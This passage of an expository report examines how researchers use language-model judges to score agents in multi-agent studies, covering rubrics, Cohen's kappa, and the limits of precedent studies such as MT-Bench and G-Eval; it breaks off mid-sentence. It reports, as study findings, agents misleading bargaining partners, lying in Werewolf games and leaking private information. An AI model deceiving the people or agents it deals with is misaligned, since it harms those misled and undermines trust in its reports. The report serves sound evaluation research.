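# Using language models to judge agents in multi-agent studies, and the limits of such measurements

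## What is being measured, and by whom

A multi-agent study is an experiment in which two or more agents, each running on a large language model, interact while researchers measure what they do. The agents may negotiate a price, play a game of hidden roles or divide up a programming task. One complete run is called an episode, and its written record is the transcript. Transcripts vary in what they include. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript includes the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its calls to software tools and what those tools return. A bargaining study may keep only offers and messages.

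Some results can be calculated directly from the environment's records. If a buyer who would pay up to $60 and a seller who would accept $40 settle at $50, each gains $10, and a script can compute that for thousands of episodes. Payoffs, votes and whether a deal closed are all outcomes of this kind. Researchers can design environments to record such outcomes directly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents submit binding offers separately from their free-text messages, so no human annotator or model has to parse the conversation to compute a payoff.

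In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over household goods, sometimes telling only one side the other's price limit. The recorded prices show that the uninformed side took the larger share of the gains, the reverse of what standard bargaining theory predicts. Their other main finding, that informed agents mislead, rests instead on scores that a language model gave after reading the conversations.

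To measure honesty and cooperation, *PieArena* (2026) combines logged deal terms with two language-model judges. One flags claims that conflict with the facts of the scenario, and the other rates each negotiator from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Studies usually measure believability by someone's impression. For example, *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) includes a 1-to-5 questionnaire item on whether the agents' behaviour was believable and consistent with their roles.

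Blaming an agent for a failure requires a claim about what caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the whole system fail. A log shows which agent wrote a step, but not whether that step caused the failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three human experts needed several rounds to annotate failure logs. They named the responsible agent and the decisive step, discussed the cases they were unsure about, and then checked one another's annotations.

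Even when logs are detailed, the usual summary can be too coarse. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 negotiating agents and found that the strongest models had reached the ceiling on deal rate but still differed in how much of the surplus they won and how accurate their beliefs about the other side were. The researchers could compute these finer measures because they had built the counterpart and knew its hidden state. These measures can't be computed the same way for a free-text conversation between two language models, and reading thousands of transcripts by hand is slow and expensive. Many studies therefore use a language model to read them.

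### Four sources of a score

Here, a judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or label an output or a transcript. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible verdicts as a numerical score, a yes or no, a choice between two items, or a selection from several options. The rubric is the written criteria and scale that the judge must apply. Using a judge is only one way to get a score from a model, and it matters very much which model does the scoring and what input it receives.

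| Arrangement | Who supplies the score | What the scorer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another developer | A model with no part in the episode | Whatever the researchers supply, often including facts that no single agent had |
| Same-model judge | A fresh copy of the model that played the agents | The same material, with no memory of having played |
| Self-report | The agent, answering a question about itself | Its own instructions, private notes and the messages that reached it |
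| Peer rating | Another agent in the same study | What the first agent showed it, plus its own private information |

An outside judge can be given more information than any participant has. In the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the judge reads the full conversation and both agents' true price limits, so it can compare the claim "I can't go below $2" with a real floor of $1.29. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents hold private facts, follow rules about who may learn them, and can write to everyone or to chosen recipients. The judge receives every agent's facts and rules, a list of what each agent should and should not have learned by the end, and the complete transcript with each message marked public or private. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which simulates agents trying to cross New York while others try to divert them, also gives its judges the agents' internal reasoning.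 Judges must still infer intent from text, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take words such as "lying" and "honesty" as metaphors.

A same-model judge can work from exactly the same file, but it has the same training as the agents and may share their blind spots. It may also show self-preference, a tendency to score its own model's output higher than the quality warrants. Some studies use one judge for both its own model and others. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as their main judge for agents running on five models: GPT-5.2 itself, GPT-5.5 from the same developer (which makes GPT-5.2 a same-family judge there), and three models from Anthropic and Alibaba. A single table of honesty scores therefore mixes three different relations between judge and agent. To address this, they had GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, score every trial again.

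A single episode can include both self-report and peer rating. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the party game Werewolf, in which a hidden minority tries to survive the villagers' debates and votes. After each public statement, the speaker privately records whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it is in that label, and whether any deception took the form of omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players record a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the votes are also logged.

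The speaker has information that the others lack, including its secret role and its private notes. But its self-label is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes whatever produced the original statement. The listeners' scores instead measure how the statement came across, so a true statement that is clumsily worded can draw more suspicion than a fluent lie. Agarwal and colleagues compute the listeners' accuracy by comparing their judgments with the speakers' own labels, so when a speaker mislabels its statement, a listener who judged it correctly is counted as wrong. They acknowledge that these labels are subjective, and that asking agents to assess themselves may change how they play.

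Some evidence suggests that peer scores are more accurate than self-scores where an answer key exists. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered the same questions and then scored every answer, including their own. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the peer scores correlated with measured accuracy at 0.904 and the self-scores at 0.538. The models were scoring factual answers, with no stake in the outcome and no history with one another. The result is a reason to distrust self-scores of performance, but it is weaker evidence about how well agents judge each other after bargaining.

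This report uses "self-evaluation" to mean any setup in which the model under study also produces the measurement. That includes self-report and the use of the same model as a judge, but not the use of a judge from another developer. Peer rating is self-evaluation when one model plays every role, but not when each role is played by a different model.

Papers use "self-evaluation" more loosely. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, gives it as another name for any use of a model as a judge, while noting that the judge is often the model that wrote the response. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses the term much more narrowly, for asking a model whether the answer it just gave is correct and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". A citation to "self-evaluation" may therefore concern an outside judge, or a probability attached to a maths answer, and provide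 no evidence about an agent's account of its own motives.

### From a concept to a score

The rest of this discussion uses an invented study as an example. Researchers run 400 bargaining episodes and give the agents a private message channel in half of them. They want to know whether the channel changes how much the agents earn and how often they deceive. The researchers take the payoffs from the log, and a judge reads each transcript and labels it deceptive or not.

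Deception is the construct here, meaning what the score is supposed to measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers evaluating generative AI, like social scientists studying ideology or democracy, can't observe abstract concepts directly and must measure them through things they can observe. They adapt a four-level framework from political science, which runs from the broad concept to an explicit definition, the instruments that produce measurements, and the measurements themselves. Their example is text that demeans social groups. They pick the groups, settle on a definition, translate it into linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, and count how often each pattern occurs. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) apply the same framework to model judges, treating the judge as the indicator, which turns a definition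 into scores.

For the bargaining study the chain might run as follows.

- **Concept:** deception, with everything people mean by it, from bluffing to flattery to strategic silence.
- **Definition:** an agent makes a claim about its own price limit, costs or alternatives that its instructions show to be false.
- **Indicator:** the judge and its rubric, applied to the transcript and both agents' private instructions.
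- **Score:** the label for each episode, and the percentage of episodes with the label "deceptive".

Because of the second step, a seller who keeps quiet about a low price limit has deceived nobody under this definition. In *WOLF*, the same silence could count as deception by omission. On the 0–4 honesty scale of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, an outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true claim scores 1, and withholding information without lying scores 2, the midpoint. Three teams using these different measures could agree on every fact in a transcript and still publish different deception rates.

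Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree, and validity is how well a score supports the interpretation researchers place on it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. If a judge labels the same transcript deceptive one day and honest the next, it has a reliability problem. A judge that treats every aggressive opening offer as a lie may do so with perfect consistency, which would make its scores reliable but not valid.

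Adding judges does not remove the difficulty. Margalit and colleagues point out that agreement between judges measures only reliability, since judges that agree may share training data, preferences or mistakes.

Even when a model judge agrees closely with people, its scores can mislead researchers who take them to measure something other than what the people rated. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated how satisfying 150 customer-service-style conversations were. Two model judges' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.846 and 0.827, against a ceiling of 0.85 between the humans. Yet satisfaction carried essentially no information about whether the agent had completed its task. One transcript that broke off mid-task, and so earned no reward, received 4.6 out of 7, the highest human rating of any deliberately degraded version. Anyone who used the judges' scores to measure success would have been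 badly wrong. A judge's scores are valid only for a particular interpretation in a particular context, so validating them in one study does not make them valid in the next.

The same scores can also give some support to the claim that one group of agents is less honest than another, but an estimate of how often sellers lie depends heavily on the choice of judge. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues ranked 16 experiments by average honesty, GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 produced nearly identical orderings (rank correlation 0.979). But on a sample of 640 trials, GPT-5.2 gave sellers the "outright lie" score in about 3% of its ratings, GLM 5.2 in 13%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 25%.

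### Agreement beyond chance

To check their judge, the researchers in the invented study have people label all 200 episodes without the private channel. The people find 20 of them deceptive. The judge catches 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 18 others.

| | Judge: deceptive | Judge: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: deceptive | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Humans: not deceptive | 18 | 162 | 180 |
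| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

Judge and humans agree on 18 + 162 = 180 episodes, or 90%. That sounds high, but most episodes are honest, and a judge that labelled every transcript "not deceptive" without reading a word would also score 90%. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping its own overall rate. The humans use "deceptive" 10% of the time and the judge 18%, so by chance they would agree on "deceptive" in 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8% of episodes and on "not deceptive" in 0.90 × 0.82 = 73.8%, which gives a Pe of 75.6%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.144 / 0.244, or about 0.59. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and the judge that never reads anything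 gets exactly this score. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

Chance agreement can be defined in more than one way. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also describes a version in which each rater tosses a fair coin, so that Pe is always 50% for two labels. With that version, the bargaining figures would give a kappa of 0.80 from the same labels. A paper that reports "kappa" should therefore name the version. For graded scales, where confusing a 1 with a 2 is a smaller error than confusing a 1 with a 5, researchers often use a weighted form of kappa, as in *CONSCIENTIA*.

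Kappa also depends on how common the label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no", but 0.77 when the split was 27 and 26, with the same observed agreement. Similarly, if 100 of the 200 bargaining episodes were deceptive and the judge still missed one deceptive episode in ten and flagged one honest episode in ten, raw agreement would stay at 90%, but kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.80. A difference in kappa between two studies, or between the two halves of this one, can therefore reflect a difference in how often agents deceive rather than in the quality of the judge.

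Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge reports too much or too little deception. The judge labels 36 of 200 episodes (18%) as deceptive, while the humans label 20 (10%), because the judge makes 18 false alarms and only two misses. If the judge's and humans' labels were swapped, kappa would still be 0.59, but the judge would report too little deception. Researchers can see the direction of the errors in the full table of counts and use the table to correct the 18% figure, provided that the human labels are a suitable standard.

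## The studies cited as precedents for model judges

Researchers who use a model judge often support the choice by citing earlier studies in which a model's verdicts matched people's. The studies usually cited date from 2022 to 2024 and tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. Even so, *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) names the best known of these studies, a 2023 paper on chatbot answers, as a foundation of the leaderboards and benchmarks that rely on model judges.

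### Preferences between chat answers

The claim that model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from that study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in categories such as writing, maths and role-play. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. The researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

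On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time and two people agreed 81% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. These figures leave out every tie, including the cases where GPT-4 reversed itself, which removes more than a third of the votes used to compare GPT-4 with people. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person agreed 66% of the time and two people 63%, while guessing would give 33%. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did, but the "over 80%" figure covers only the comparisons in which both judges had a clear preference.

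Agreement also rose with the difference between the two models, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues later tested judges on systems of similar ability and found that every judge's correlation with human judgments was worryingly low. In the invented bargaining study, the same model plays in both halves of the experiment and only the private channel differs, so the difference the judge has to detect may well be small.

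Zheng and colleagues measured general helpfulness and acknowledged that they had largely neglected honesty and harmlessness. They expected similar methods to work for these if researchers changed the prompt, but their data can't confirm this.

Two of their smaller findings are also relevant to long transcripts. When they split a two-question conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 struggled to locate the assistant's earlier answer, and showing the whole conversation at once greatly reduced the problem. On ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve alone. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that answer as a reference, the failures fell to three. A judge that reads a seller's confident claim about its costs may be misled in the same way unless it also receives the true costs.

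### Ratings of stories and summaries

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave models the same instructions and questions as human raters. Three English teachers and four models each rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to its prompt. The teachers rated the human stories higher on all four criteria, as did the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. The two weaker models showed no clear preference.

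Agreement about individual stories was much weaker. Chiang and Lee measured it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between the teachers' average ratings and text-davinci-003's ratings ran from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. Ignoring ties, the two orderings agree on 56% of pairs when tau is 0.12 and about 72% when it is 0.43. Some of this weakness comes from the teachers, who barely agreed with one another about likability.

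The study therefore supports using a judge to compare the averages of two very different groups, but gives much less support for using one to identify which of 400 bargaining episodes were deceptive. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) raises the same problem for search engines. Researchers often check whether a model judge ranks whole systems as people do, but agreement on rankings can hide disagreement over whether a particular document is relevant.

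Chiang and Lee noticed that text-davinci-003 rated more generously than the teachers and ChatGPT more harshly. They argued that comparisons between systems remain meaningful as long as the same evaluator scores all of them. This works if the judge makes the same errors in every group, which researchers can't assume in a multi-agent study. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which researchers wanted to count false assertions, but their judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent could therefore be marked down for reporting a teammate's error. The mismatch was related to the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison instead of merely adding noise. It appeared again when labels from three capable judges were scored in the original way. Something similar could happen in the bargaining study. If agents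 use the private channel to accuse one another of lying, a judge that counts quoted falsehoods will find more deception in that half even if nobody lies more.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, turned the rating prompt into a more elaborate procedure, which many later papers cite. The judge receives a description of the task and a criterion such as coherence, and writes its own list of evaluation steps. It then receives those steps along with the text and fills in a score, usually from 1 to 5. Because models tend to give the same whole number again and again, Liu and colleagues average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

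score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a possible score and p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives that score. GPT-4 did not output these probabilities, so the researchers sampled 20 answers per text and used each score's frequency as its probability. If 12 of the 20 answers were 4 and 8 were 3, the final score would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

The main test used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. G-Eval's rank correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.514, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier automatic method and 0.165 for ROUGE-L, a traditional measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A correlation of 0.514 still leaves a lot of disagreement about individual summaries. Liu and colleagues also found that, in a separate set of summaries, G-Eval gave higher average scores to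 those written by GPT-3.5 than to those written by people, even where human judges had preferred the human ones.

The SummEval figure also depends on which people supplied the ratings. SummEval has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers, and Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with both. Across the four qualities, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A larger judge did not close the gap. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article, whereas the experts' ratings also varied with the system that had written the summary. Narayanan tested one dataset and one family of models, and could not establish why the two groups differed.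 Still, the result shows that a paper reporting a judge's agreement with humans needs to specify which humans supplied the ratings.

Chehbouni and colleagues also find that later papers changed the rating task when they used SummEval to test model judges. The original raters scored five summaries side by side on a 1-to-5 scale. Later papers asked models to score one summary at a time or to choose between two. They also used different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and defined fluency differently or not at all. As a result, two papers that report agreement on SummEval may have given their judges different tasks.

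### Model feedback and model-written tests

Two 2022 papers from Anthropic are precedents for using models to supervise or test other models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. They first tested whether a model could recognise the better of two replies, using 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic researchers had written. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest models approached the accuracy of a scoring model trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels.

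They then used the method to train an assistant. A model chose the better of two replies to each harmful request, following a short written principle. A second model learned to score replies from these choices and from human labels for helpfulness, and its scores guided further training of the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned from human feedback about harm.

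This is good evidence that a model can apply a written principle to two short replies, and that its choices are useful for training. But training can succeed even when many individual labels are wrong, as long as the labels favor the better reply on average. Wrong labels are a bigger problem when estimating how often agents deceive, because false alarms can inflate the estimate, as they did in the bargaining example.

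Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used models to generate 154 datasets of questions that test how models behave. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the questions' labels. Because they were checking the questions and answer keys, this result supports using models to produce test material but has little bearing on whether a model can score what several agents wrote in a long exchange.

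### Judging an agent's work

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the most tempting citation for studies of agents. Its judge is itself an agent that can look for evidence. It maps the files in a software project, finds and reads the relevant ones, retrieves passages from the record of the developer's actions, and decides whether the project meets a stated requirement. Zhuge and colleagues tested it on 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images at a given resolution in a given folder. Three systems attempted every task. Three human experts checked the results separately, disagreeing on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, and then debated until they agreed.

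Without access to the developer's record of actions, the agentic judge matched that consensus on 84% to 90% of requirements, depending on the system. An ordinary model judge matched it on 60% to 84%, and the individual experts averaged 85% to 89%. The ordinary judge did best on the system that met the fewest requirements. For that system "not met" is usually the right answer, just as "not deceptive" usually is in the bargaining study.

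*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a later review, presents the method as a way to evaluate "the entire trajectory", meaning everything the agent did on the way to its result. In the experiment, though, the trajectory was an optional extra input, which the researchers had collected by hand. With it, the agentic judge's agreement rose from 89% to 92% for one system and from 84% to 87% for another, and stayed at 90% for the third. In every case, the researchers asked the judge only whether the finished project met a requirement, not whether the agent had behaved honestly or cooperatively on the way.

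Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts. This made the judge worse, because one mistaken verdict could lead to others. Anyone who has a judge score a negotiation turn by turn, with its earlier scores in view, should check for the same effect.

Later papers identify ways to extend the study. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) notes that the original tasks mainly test whether a program runs and produces output in the right format, and proposes broader criteria. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) lists extending the method beyond code as an open challenge.

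### Carrying agreement from one task to another

Researchers typically cite the finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chat answers was better. They infer that strong language models judge text much as people do, and therefore that their own judge, with their own rubric, measures what they want to measure. Outside multi-agent research, for example, *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) cites both Zheng and colleagues and *G-Eval* before using GPT-4 to score AI therapists on empathy, logical coherence and guidance. Neither precedent had tested empathy in therapy. The researchers also hired two psychotherapists to evaluate the responses, which is much better support than the citations.

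The bargaining study would extend the inference further. A preference between two answers is partly a matter of taste, while deception, as the study defines it, depends on facts in the agents' private instructions. The judge must read a whole negotiation and keep track of which speaker knew what. It must also label each transcript without a second one for comparison, and most transcripts will contain no deception. Each of these differences could reduce accuracy, and the 85% figure can't be used to estimate by how much.

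In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether agreement carries over. They collected 20 datasets with human judgments and had 11 models make the same judgments, using the human raters' original instructions where available. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rank correlation for graded scores. GPT-4o had the highest average on graded scores and tied for the highest on categories. Some of its results follow.

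| Dataset and what it covers | Measure | GPT-4o and humans | One human and the pooled human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-natural: following instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | Not available |
| LLMBar-adversarial: the same, on adversarial cases | Kappa | 0.58 | Not available |
| DICES-990: safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe-generation: quality of recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
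| Topical Chat: quality of dialogue | Rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |

A researcher who had validated GPT-4o on recipes would have had no warning about its performance on dialogue. How hard the tasks are for people does not fully explain the spread in scores, since the models scored well below humans on most datasets with a human comparison. Agreement also varied between properties within the same dataset. The low safety scores need some caution, because models often refused to label such material or gave explanations instead, and the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones.

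Reported correlations can differ widely even on the same benchmark. In *G-Eval*, Liu and colleagues reported an average rank correlation of 0.588 for GPT-4 on Topical-Chat, while Bavaresco and colleagues got 0.26 for GPT-4o with different prompts and a somewhat different set of ratings. On SummEval the figures were 0.514 and 0.35. Citing *G-Eval* therefore doesn't show that a judge with a different prompt and model will match the published correlation.

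Bavaresco and colleagues found that models correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded judgments. Narayanan found the reverse on SummEval, so there seems to be no simple rule for which group a model judge will agree with more. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. This is a concern for multi-agent studies, whose transcripts are almost entirely machine-written.

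This evidence has two limits. Bavaresco and colleagues did not study general preferences between pairs of answers, so their results don't contradict those of Zheng and colleagues. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4o, so the specific scores are out of date. Better models may well make fewer reading errors, but they can't fix a question that doesn't match the construct, as the 2026 teammate-error case illustrates, and researchers will still have to decide which group of people should set the standard.

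### What a precedent can justify

A defender of these citations can fairly reply that a paper need not invent its own methods. The precedents show that a model can follow a rubric and produce scores related to human judgment. They also supply tested procedures, such as judging each pair in both orders and giving the judge a reference answer. Chiang and Lee paid $140 for one teacher to rate 200 stories, and less than $5 for the best model they used through a paid interface. They add that a model's ratings are easier to reproduce, as long as the developer keeps the model available, and that its score for one story doesn't depend on the stories it rated before. The teachers' disagreements show that human raters are an imperfect standard too.

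This is a good argument for trying a judge, but it doesn't establish that the judge works on the new task. The claims in the precedents are also more modest than those in some papers that cite them. Chiang and Lee recommend model ratings as a cheap check during development, alongside human evaluation, and Zhuge and colleagues call their system a proof of concept. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human judgments of the specific task before using it. The time this takes varies a great deal. The three experts in the software study spent 86.5 hours on their evaluations, while labelling a sample of short negotiations would take far less.

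A study can also cite a closer precedent, such as SOTOPIA, in which people and a model scored the same role-played conversations between agents. Agreement figures are more informative when the earlier task is closer to the new one, though a new rubric or judge still needs its own check. The standard citations provide the following support for the bargaining study.

| Precedent | What the model did | What it supports | What it leaves unshown |
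|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chose between two chat answers | Using a judge to approximate people's general preferences | Accuracy on honesty, or on long exchanges between agents |
| Chiang and Lee | Rated short stories and altered news headlines | Comparing averages when the groups differ clearly | Reliable labels for single items |
| Liu and colleagues | Rated summaries and chatbot replies | Using written criteria and weighted scores | The same correlation with another prompt, model or group of raters |
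| Bai and colleagues | Chose the better reply under a written principle | Using model feedback in training | Accurate estimates of how often a behaviour occurs |
| Perez and colleagues | Wrote test questions with answer labels | Using models to produce test material | Accurate scoring of transcripts |
| Zhuge and colleagues | Checked software against stated requirements | Letting a judge gather evidence about finished work | Judgments of motive, honesty or cooperation |

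## How a separate judge scores and labels agent transcripts

A judge can give an agent a score, such as 7 out of 10 for reaching its goal, or attach a label, such as "deceptive" or "never asked its partner for information". In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) described an early procedure for scoring conversations between agents, which later studies build on. They used GPT-4 to generate 90 social scenarios and 40 characters, checked them by hand, and had pairs of language models play the parts. In one scenario, a person is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100. Both agents know this, but each also has a private goal. The buyer's is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. The agents alternate for at most 20 turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, gesture, act or leave. GPT-4 then scores each agent on seven scales.

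In one episode of the invented bargaining study, for example, the seller's instructions allow it to accept $40 or more, and the buyer's allow it to pay up to $60. The seller writes, "I can't go below $48", and they settle on $52. The judge has to decide whether the seller deceived the buyer.

### From a transcript to a verdict

The judge needs to see the private instructions that show the claim about $48 is false. Each message also needs its speaker's name, or the judge may blame the buyer for something the seller wrote. YS and colleagues number each message by round and speaker, so the judge can cite the exact message behind a verdict and a reader can look it up.

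Researchers sometimes shorten long transcripts, which also risks removing text needed to judge them. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared a model judge with human reviewers on solutions to maths problems. In four of 178 cases, the judge and the reviewers disagreed about whether the final answer was correct, and incomplete text explained all four disagreements. In two of them, Beesetty's document preparation had cut the final answer from the reviewers' copy, but the judge could still see it. In a negotiation, the missing end might contain the seller's admission that it could accept a lower price after all.

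The judge then needs a rubric, because a one-line definition of deception leaves many cases unclear, such as a seller who writes "I'd hate to go below $48". YS and colleagues settle such cases in the prompt. Their prompt for detecting leaks of private information counts a paraphrase or an approximate figure as a leak, but not the mere mention of a topic. For example, an agent may suggest discussing a contract's early termination clause, but it may not reveal that the penalty is 35% of the remaining fees. Each measure has its own prompt and checklist, and the judge must decide every item separately.

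The judge usually fills in fixed fields that software can read. Zhou and colleagues ask it to give each agent a whole-number score and a reason on each scale. In the bargaining study, the fields could be the agent's name, a yes or no, the number of the deceptive message and a short explanation. YS and colleagues ask only for verdicts on individual items and calculate the scores in code, so the judge does no arithmetic.

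The judge sometimes returns a blank form. Beesetty excluded 60 of 2,376 records, 43 because the form was blank and the rest because of other errors. One of the 12 models under study lost 28 of its 198 records, while five lost none. If scoring fails more often on long or chaotic transcripts, excluding them makes the remaining transcripts look more orderly than the full set.

### Prompt, scale and model

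Researchers usually choose a judge's prompt, scale and model by intuition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured how much these choices change the results. They combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, which gave 120 judges. Each judge rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. They compared these ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence. In a second experiment, 60 judges were given the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and decided whether other answers to those questions were correct. These judges varied in model, prompt detail and how much the model reasoned before answering.

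Most judges came close to the human ratings. After conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, the mean difference between a judge's average and the human average was 0.11 points. The table shows how much the results changed when the researchers varied one choice and held the others fixed. Its last column covers leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer.

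| Choice | Average shift in sentiment rating | Average shift in toxicity rating | Average shift in leniency on exam answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 points | 0.19 points | Not tested |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 points | 0.15 points | 18.1 percentage points |
| Model | 0.08 points | 0.15 points | 23.2 percentage points |
| Amount of reasoning | Not tested | Not tested | 2.3 percentage points |

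The choice of scale affected toxicity ratings the most, moving their average by up to 0.93 points. Nearly all of that came from the −3 to 3 scale, and without it the choice of scale moved the ratings by only 0.07 points on average. Judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they read zero as "neutral" and not "moderately toxic". A scale centred on zero makes sense for something that can go either way, such as Zhou and colleagues' rating of whether a relationship got worse or better, but it would be a poor choice for rating the amount of deception in a message.

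The choice of model largely determined whether a judge rated too high or too low, and each model tended to err in the same direction on sentiment and toxicity. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models were the most accurate at least once for sentiment, and six for toxicity. Averaging the ratings of three judges that ran on different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

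Changing the prompt hardly affected accuracy on the exam answers, but it did change the type of error. With the shortest prompt, 81% of errors were lenient, compared with 52% with the longest. The balance between the two types of error affects estimates of how often something happens. The bargaining judge, for example, overcounted because it made 18 false alarms and only two misses.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that judges are broadly reliable and recommend simple prompts and cheaper models. That advice fits the tasks they tested, which were single sentences and short answers with a reference, but their results support it less well for harder judgments. On the 47 most ambiguous exam answers, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time. For toxicity, the more subjective of the two ratings, longer prompts brought the judges' scores closer to people's. The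 answer key for the exam questions also came mostly from the judges' consensus, so their average accuracy of 96.5% is somewhat inflated. Deciding whether a seller's vague remark amounts to deception is probably closer to the ambiguous cases than to the easy ones.

### From single verdicts to a result

After the judge has read every transcript, the researchers must combine its verdicts, and even a simple percentage depends on whether they count episodes or agents. If sellers deceive in 10% of episodes and buyers in a different 10%, then 20% of episodes contain deception, but only 10% of agents deceived anyone. The 400 bargaining episodes would also produce 800 agent scores, but these are not all independent, because a buyer's behavior depends on the seller it meets. Zhou and colleagues saw this dependence when GPT-4 and a weaker model had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The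 weaker model kept ignoring GPT-4's questions, and both failed.

Combining several scales into one number can also give some scales more influence than others and let a gain on one hide a loss on another. Zhou and colleagues take the plain average of their seven scales, although three run from 0 to 10, two from −5 to 5 and two from −10 to 0. The three scales that run from 0 to 10 contribute 20.63 of the 23.17 points in GPT-4's summed average scores. The two scales on which an agent can only lose points, keeping secrets and following social rules, changed the total by less than 1%. An agent that lost three points for leaking a secret and gained three for learning something new would also get the same overall score as if it had done neither.

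YS and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of compensation by multiplying their measures:

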